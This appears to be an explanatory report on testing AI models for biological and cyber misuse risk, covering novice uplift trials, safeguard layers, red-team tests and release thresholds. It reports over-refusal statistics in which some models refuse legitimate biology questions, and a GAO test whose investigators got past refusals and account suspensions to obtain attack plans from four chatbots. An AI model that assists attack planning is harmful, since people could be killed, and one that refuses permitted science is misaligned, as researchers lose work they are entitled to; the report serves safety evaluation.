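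According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably produce scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

None of this shows that a beginner could do the work. The expert who writes a test question has already decided which facts matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, may describe the problem badly, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The beginner then has to carry out the advice by hand and may wait days to learn whether it worked. On the other hand, a model that fails the hardest questions could still be useful to someone who needs help with easy ones.

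### A laboratory trial of 153 novices

The best evidence on what beginners can do comes from an eight-week trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of this trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

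The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI, then 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless.

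Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out the method, choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

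The AI group did slightly better on most other measures, with a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and a lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

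Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each plausible effect size is. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The estimate for a typical task also doesn't imply that gains multiply from task to task, since in the same model AI made success on the whole core sequence only 1.32 times as likely.

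### How many people a trial needs

It would be easy to read 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that AI didn't help, but the trial was too small for that. Suppose AI really doubled the chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as the power of the trial, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

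n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)²

The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The second reflects how much each group's result varies by chance, and the last is the size of the difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317 people per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 320. The trial would have needed about 640 people in total, more than four times as many as it had. It would still have needed about 250 per group with the less demanding one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for an improvement.

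The same formula gives very different answers for other effects.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.42 times as high) | About 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice as high) | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (three times as high) | About 100 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% (the result for growing cells) | About 200 |

Hong and colleagues chose a sensible sample size for the results they expected. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. But the work proved much harder than they and their advisers had thought. At the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

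The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one. It probably would not have detected a doubling, which would matter a great deal to anyone estimating risk.

The organisations involved could afford a larger trial. METR (2026) puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so one with 640 people might cost around $8 million if costs rose in proportion. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year and developers release new models every few months.

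An even smaller laboratory study appeared to favour AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. The task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of those without it.

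This result could easily be luck. If four of the ten people were going to succeed whichever group they were in, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what a beginner could do alone. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two of them.

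Romero-Severson and colleagues call their study a pilot and argue that such research should concentrate on how AI helps rather than on statistical significance. They learned, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which would have given Hong and colleagues more data on the later tasks. This advice is good for understanding the problem, but someone deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how much it helps, and a study of ten people is too small to show that.

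### Why a computer-based study found a large effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) seemed to find the opposite in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' results. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues also compared the beginners with AI to experts on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the beginners did better on three.

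The study had two groups. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, using AI on alternate tasks. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

The size of the effect is less certain than the range suggests, because only ten people supplied the answers for most of the question sets. The comparison may also be unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. In one of the long tasks, however, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably made the benefit of AI look smaller.

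The difference between the two studies can't be due to newer models, because participants in both used models from the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It can't be due to safeguards either. Hong and colleagues had the filters switched off, and almost 90% of the participants in the computer-based study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

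The main difference is what counted as success. In the computer-based study, a participant succeeded by submitting the right answer, which a model could often supply. The models often scored higher alone than people did using them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, a right answer was not enough, because participants had to ask the right question, recognise a good reply, choose the right materials and carry out the work. An error at any point could ruin several days' effort.

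Hong and colleagues also suspect that their participants didn't get the most out of the models. For example, about 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

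The two results are therefore compatible. Models from 2025 made beginners much better at answering biology questions and probably somewhat better at practical biological work.

### Comparing one model with another

Reflection's own study with human participants tested only whether Beam would help a would-be attacker more than Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The 20 participants had no scientific background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project that nobody carried out, and a specialist marked the plans against 14 criteria.

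The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten people who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the averages would have been close.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help, but the study can't support this because it had no group without AI. It offers some evidence that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, which is the comparison that matters for marginal risk, but this evidence comes from very few participants. Beam also refuses many dangerous requests, so some of its low scores may reflect refusals, which an attacker could remove, rather than a lack of ability.

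The high score deserves more attention than the averages. Threat modelling for biology is mostly about the rare person who succeeds, and a study in which one person in ten does far better than the rest can't rule that person out. With an observed rate of one in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, by the same method used earlier for AISI's cyber ranges. It would have been useful to follow up by examining what that participant did differently and whether other people could learn to do it.

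The much larger planning study by Gupta and colleagues did include people without AI, but it too stopped at written plans.

### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

Many specialists think that written plans miss the main obstacle, which is the need for tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn delicate laboratory procedures from mentors, through muscle memory and the senses, and that reading everything on the internet is no substitute.

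History gives some support to this view. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argues that analysts were wrong to treat biological weapons like nuclear ones, where the main constraint is access to materials and technology. Biological technology is widely sold for legitimate purposes, so these weapons would be easy to make if access were the main obstacle. She suggests that the main obstacle is instead know-how that is hard to pass on.

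SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that governments shouldn't treat inexperience as protection.

People disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. A state programme that needs to produce a reliable weapon in quantity faces problems that a lone attacker with smaller ambitions can ignore, so the Soviet experience doesn't necessarily apply to someone working alone. "Tacit knowledge" also covers everything from steady hands to judgement built up over years, and steady hands are much easier to acquire.

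The trial of 153 novices produced some evidence against each side. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. But very few participants completed the whole core sequence, even with eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and models they could question at any time.

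In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND looked more closely at where people went wrong, using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose a method and decide which of the available materials to use. They could make these choices entirely on a computer.

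The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture:

| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
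| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

About half of the people who requested materials therefore had no chance of success by the time they started the practical work. The models had often given them wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

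Of the 29 people who used the right materials and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so practical skill was also a substantial obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the lab.

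The analysis weakens the claim that a lack of hands-on skill was the only barrier, but it doesn't support calling that barrier a myth. SecureBio has a position in the dispute, and Mak is an author of both articles, but the records are specific enough for someone else to check the count.

### What this implies for newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that newer models handle badly written questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. They note that specialised systems such as Biomni Lab now make far fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences, the task on which the general models gave users poor help.

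Better advice removes one obstacle, but others may still limit how many people succeed. A beginner would still have to follow the advice correctly, notice when something had gone wrong and complete the later tasks. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only a small improvement in a 2026 repeat, but they predicted the first trial's results poorly, so their forecast offers little reassurance.

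Both laboratory studies described here used models released in 2025 or earlier. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The 2025 result probably understates how much newer models can help a beginner, but the size of the gap will remain unknown until such trials produce results.

All four studies also recruited novices, so they do not show how much AI helps trained scientists, such as those in the cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. A trial with experts would be harder to run because researchers would struggle to find enough specialists with similar experience to form two comparable groups.

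### Biological AI tools and automated laboratories

Chatbots are only one kind of AI that could change what people can do in biology. Biological AI tools are trained on data such as protein structures and genome sequences, and produce designs instead of advice. A question-and-answer test or a trial with beginners can miss their effect entirely, because most beginners would not know what to ask the tools for or how to make the resulting designs.

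Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. This is direct evidence that the models can design working genomes, because the researchers made and tested the viruses instead of relying on a computer's prediction.

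The result was much weaker evidence about weapons, because the viruses infect bacteria, not people, and experienced scientists ran the project. But it casts doubt on safety rules based only on computing power, since a relatively small model trained on the right biological data can produce designs like these. Whether a DNA supplier would recognise such a design in an order is a question for synthesis screening.

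Few people can use biological design tools well, but a general-purpose model might operate one for them. It could turn a request in ordinary language into the right commands, run the tool and interpret the output. Testers therefore need to examine the model and the tool together. Even if each seems harmless alone, the combination might be more useful, particularly to someone with scientific training but no background in computing.

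A general model can also help automate some manual laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), the source of the DNA design task on which Reflection tested Beam, describes an experiment in which a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot. The robot successfully assembled DNA in all three attempts, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing. The model's first instructions often contained errors, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment, but it corrected them after receiving the error message.

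Three successes out of three is consistent with a true success rate from 44% to 100%. The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. The researchers think this is because it didn't always check its own work in the simulated tests, whereas with the real robot they kept returning the errors to it until the instructions ran. The simulation made the model look worse than it was, although computer-based tests usually exaggerate what happens in a laboratory.

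Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have since connected more of the process with AutoDNA, a system they described in *Nature* and that Turner (2026) discusses in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. Its AI agents take a request in ordinary language, plan an experiment and run the equipment. In one demonstration, they stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

A user of AutoDNA needs less practical skill than someone working at a bench, so the dispute over tacit knowledge matters less where such a system is available. But the system still depended on skilled people, who built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, dealt with equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals. Turner points out that the *Nature* paper doesn't establish that beginners could do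 dangerous work with such a system, or measure how much it would help them.

Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab that could study these combinations. The lab aims to speed up medical research with AI and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab could therefore get two-thirds of its money from companies whose models it is supposed to make safer, so it will need clear rules on who chooses the tests and who can publish the results.

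## Testing the safeguards

Most of the capability tests described so far ran with safeguards reduced or off. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Developers combine several kinds, each of which catches a different kind of misuse.

### Layers of protection

Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, which stops people who ask openly. The model has to judge intent from the conversation. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse when the context points to illicit intent, even if the information would be acceptable in another context.

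Filters are programs separate from the model that check requests on the way in and answers on the way out. An output filter can stop a dangerous answer even after someone has got the model to produce it, and engineers can update a filter without retraining the model.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges. Twenty related questions about laboratory supplies in a week suggest a project, even though any one of them may be innocent. Monitoring often happens after the fact, so it may shorten misuse without preventing the first harmful answer. GAO describes a developer that collects information on users who break its rules and restricts their access.

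Verified access screens users rather than individual requests. A virologist or security professional who proves who they are and where they work gets answers that are unavailable in the public product. Some cyber defenders similarly get early access to new models.

Anthropic told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Three layers that each miss 10% of misuse would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently. They probably don't fail independently, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

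### Planning the test

The threat model determines who the testers are and what resources they get. To represent a curious amateur, planners might give one person a free account and an afternoon. To represent an organised group, they might give ten specialists several months, many accounts and some knowledge of how the filters work. Planners also decide which layers of safeguards are active during the test. If the developer exempts the testers' accounts from suspension, the team can work faster, but the test doesn't measure how well account monitoring would stop them.

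Before the test begins, the planners define what counts as breaking the safeguards. A loose definition includes any substantive answer to a forbidden question, which can exaggerate the danger. A strict definition requires a specialist to confirm that the answer is accurate and would help an attacker past the bottleneck in the threat model, but it can miss partial answers that an attacker could combine.

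A skilled team with enough time will usually find a way past the safeguards, so a pass or fail result is not very informative. It is more useful to measure how much effort the team needed, how many forbidden topics the same method opens up, and how quickly the developer fixes the gap.

Suppose a red team breaks one product's safeguards in six hours, but its method gets an answer to only one forbidden question, and the developer fixes the flaw in two days. A rival product takes the team 60 hours to break, but that method works on almost every forbidden question, and the fix takes three weeks. The rival took ten times as long to break, yet it may well be more dangerous. Whoever finds a broad method can pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves.

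### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, describes two scenarios, one in which an attacker builds an explosive device to cause mass casualties and another in which an attacker damages the electrical grid to cause economic harm. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

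In less than 12 hours, each of the four platforms supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, including methods and specific locations. All four also applied safeguards, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques and which platform produced each result.

Investigators assembled the finished plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They then checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists several errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match the intended event.

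One company told GAO that about a third of the more than 300 prompts it reviewed had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. An attacker needs only the few answers that get through, however strong the overall record seems. Account monitoring seems to have added little. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

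All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Their other replies raised more specific points:

- Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison without AI and so had not measured uplift. It also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.
- OpenAI questioned how much of each plan came from ChatGPT and how much from the investigators. It also ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers.
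- Google pointed to its checks before release and its ban on dangerous uses.
- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

Anthropic's objection is sound. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Its summary nevertheless states that the platforms assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months, although GAO did not test that comparison.

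GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. GAO tested each platform once, on one scenario. By the Wilson method, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate from about 21% to 100%.

OpenAI's rerun is weak evidence that it fixed the problem. The old requests seem to work less well on the new model, but a real attacker would adapt to each refusal, and nobody outside OpenAI verified the result. SpaceXAI's reply is more worrying than reassuring, because paying for an account is poor evidence of good intentions.

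The test is good evidence that determined people could get forbidden help from all four products in spring 2026. It provides little evidence about biological or cyber misuse, for which some developers have added special protections. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work, told FedScoop that she would look into requiring more rigorous safety testing.

### What a passed test proves

If GAO's investigators had failed to bypass the safeguards, that would have shown only that this team, with its skill and accounts, found no way to do so in 12 hours on those versions of the products. Another team might still have succeeded. GAO reports that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

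Many attackers can also make far more attempts than one red team. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success. A red team that makes 300 attempts has about a 41% chance of finding nothing, while attackers who make 1,000 attempts between them have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Specialist testers may be better than most attackers, which makes it more reassuring when a safeguard passes their test, but only if they had at least as much time and access as the attackers in the threat model.

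A passed test can also go out of date within weeks, because developers change their filters and models after release. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models refused high-risk biology questions, then repeated the test on four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run.

| Model | High-risk questions refused, first run | High-risk questions refused, 2 July |
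|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Three of the four had changed substantially, two of them for the worse. Gemini had improved, and the share of its refusals that came from filters around the model had risen from none in the first run to almost all in July. A safeguard result therefore needs a date and a product version, and developers need to repeat the test after each significant change.

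### Finding ten harmful requests in a million

When misuse is rare, even a good filter can flag mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It finds 9 or 10 harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the flagged requests are harmless, even though the filter classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly.

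To bring the false alarms down to the number of real cases, the developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless requests about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. Checking the flagged requests a second time is usually easier. This second check covers only about 1,000 requests instead of a million, so it can use a slower, more expensive AI model that reads the whole conversation instead of one message. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms.

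| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 9.5 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 9.0 | About 20 | About 1 in 3 |

A person can read the remaining 29 or so requests carefully before anyone loses an account or the developer calls the police. The second check also wrongly clears some misuse that the first filter caught, so the share detected falls from 95% to about 90%. If the developer makes the first filter more sensitive to compensate, more false alarms reach the second check.

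The overall error rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. A virologist may trigger a biology filter every day, while a poet will almost never trigger it. Suppose virologists send 2,000 of the million requests, and half the false alarms fall on them. The filter then wrongly flags 500 of their requests, or 25%, even though its overall error rate is still 0.1%.

Verified access helps with this problem. If the developer checks the virologists' identities and handles their requests under separate rules, about 500 false alarms remain among the public. The share of flagged public requests that are harmful then rises from about 1 in 106 to 1 in 54, and the virologists can continue their work.

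A professional title does not prove good intentions, and the users in Anthropic's five biological cases were all working scientists. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users and decide which questions even those users may not ask.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

BioTIER measures both sides of this problem with questions that models should refuse and questions they should answer. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe, and models should refuse to answer them for general users. Another 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, and Marshall and colleagues would let models answer them for verified researchers. The other 144 concern harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects, and models should answer them for everyone.

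Refusal rates on the risky questions, the first two groups combined, ranged from 5.6% for the least cautious model to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly refused 95.5% of the risky questions and answered 78.7% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions that the two Claude models refused were close to risky subjects rather than about general biology.

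Counting only the harmless questions underestimates how much strict refusals hinder scientists. More than a third of the questions that models should refuse to answer for the public are ones that Marshall and colleagues would let verified researchers ask. A model without verified access can score perfectly on BioTIER only by refusing to answer those questions for researchers too.

Protection can improve without causing more mistaken refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points between the two runs, while its answers to harmless questions changed by no more than about two points.

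BioTIER tests ordinary refusals, not resistance to attack. Each question was asked on its own, and nobody tried to persuade a model to answer after it refused. The scoring also counted any substantive answer as a non-refusal, even if it was wrong, so a low refusal rate doesn't show how much a model would help an attacker. The test did reveal a weakness shared by most of the 52 models, which answered every question on one high-risk topic. Marshall and colleagues left the topic unnamed for safety.

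Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found higher refusal rates for some models on a different set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Human reviewers had yet to check the question set's labels, so some of the questions may be less harmless than their labels suggest.

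The study's main contribution is a way to work out which layer blocked a question. Mahato took the share of risky questions a system blocked and subtracted the share of harmless questions it blocked, first for a developer's product alone and then with an extra filter added. A system that blocks everything or nothing scores zero.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 without added filters refused all 47 risky questions and 21 of the 47 matching harmless ones, for a score of 55.3 percentage points, the difference between the two refusal rates. Adding one filter did not change the score, and adding another lowered it by 4.3 points. A reader who saw only the final scores might have credited the filters with protection that came entirely from Anthropic's model. But the comparison also put the filters at a disadvantage, because Claude already refused every risky question they could have caught.

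Mahato then tested 104 new pairs of questions, each with one harmless question and one that a model should refuse. Before the test, he set a 20% limit on interference with the harmless questions.

| System | Risky questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 92 of 104 | 31 of 104 |
| With a filter based on word patterns | 95 of 104 | 31 of 104 |
| With a filter based on a Gemini model | 92 of 104 | 42 of 104 |

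Both combinations failed, blocking 29.8% and 40.4% of the harmless questions. The Gemini filter caught no additional risky questions overall and blocked 11 more harmless ones. Mahato counted unreadable filter outputs against the filter, which may explain some of those blocks. The filters were examples chosen for the study, not ones that developers use in their products.

These rates do not apply to biology in general. On ordinary research questions from LAB-Bench, the combination with the word-pattern filter blocked nothing and the one with the Gemini filter blocked 3.7%. As with BioTIER, wrongful blocking mainly affects people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work, which strengthens the case for verified access. Mahato measured refusals and answers, not harm, and does not claim that any of these systems reduces biological risk.

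### Open-weight models

Safeguard tests are much less useful for open-weight models. Filters and account monitoring normally run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer. The user can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Limiting access to verified users fails as soon as one of them passes on a copy.

OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's risky questions, the highest rate among the open-weight models tested. Even a 100% refusal rate would apply only to the model as downloaded, because users can then remove the refusals. The developer can't repair copies that people already have, so a fix reaches only those who choose the new version. Testers therefore need to remove the refusals themselves and measure what the model can still do.

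Developers can also act before release by leaving the highest-risk material out of the training data, as Marshall and colleagues recommend. Users can't simply switch that protection off, but they might be able to restore the missing knowledge with further training, so testers need to try that too.

Open-weight models also limit what a strict developer can achieve alone. One of them answered 95.2% of BioTIER's risky questions, and adding the answers of five other models raised the total only to 97.5%. BioTIER did not grade these answers for accuracy, and open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by some months. A refusal from a leading closed model can therefore still deny an attacker a better answer than an open-weight model would give, but only until open-weight models catch up.

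## Judging the results and deciding on release

After testing, someone at the company has to decide whether to release the model to customers. The test results rarely determine that decision on their own, because thresholds need interpreting and every test leaves something out. The decision also depends heavily on how the company treats those gaps.

### From a test result to a decision

Managers first compare the capability result with a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds the threshold, the company introduces stricter safeguards.

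The managers then allow for what the test may have missed. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a practice network and the model scores 40%. Suppose also that better tools and more attempts later raised earlier models' scores by 5 to 15 percentage points. With similar improvements, this model would probably score between 45% and 55%, so the managers can't say that it falls below the threshold. A cautious company treats that uncertainty as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards.

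Next, they check whether the safeguards address the remaining risk. The safeguards have to stop the attackers in the threat model from getting the particular help that crossed the threshold, and a high refusal rate on other subjects doesn't make up for failing to do so.

The company can then release the model to everyone, restrict it or withhold it. Restricting it usually means giving the public a version with strict safeguards and vetted users a more permissive one. If the model is closed, the company can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model later, so a mistake is partly reversible. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which therefore needs a wider margin of safety before release.

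### The named thresholds

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's general definitions, under which a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical model could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because a model that capable could cause serious damage if someone stole it or if it broke out of a test.

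Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives the wording of CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises CB-2.

| Threshold | Subject | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Biology and chemistry | Help a novice who is pursuing a known pathogen |
| OpenAI Critical | Biology and chemistry | Help an expert who is pursuing a new pathogen |
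| OpenAI Critical | Cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Biology and chemistry | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
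| Anthropic CB-2 | Biology and chemistry | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |

In biology, both companies separate novices repeating known work from experts attempting something new.

Anthropic revised CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, in force since 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, the earlier wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. It may also have raised the threshold, since a model that saves such a team a year of work but can't replace its leading specialist could meet only the old definition. The new wording gives testers a clearer idea of what to look for, but a company that rewrites a threshold while its models are improving quickly should expect outsiders to ask which models would have crossed the old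 one.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring and containment. OpenAI held back its largest training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later.

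OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI discounted the result because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws.

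OpenAI's specialists then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

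This evidence doesn't quite match the definition. The first Critical condition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI's specialists had tested two products. Irregular also saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. Someone applying the definition strictly could have left the model at High.

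OpenAI was right to choose the higher level. Calling a High model Critical burdens the company with some delay and extra security, whereas the opposite mistake would mostly hurt other people. Astra's later success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, also supports the decision.

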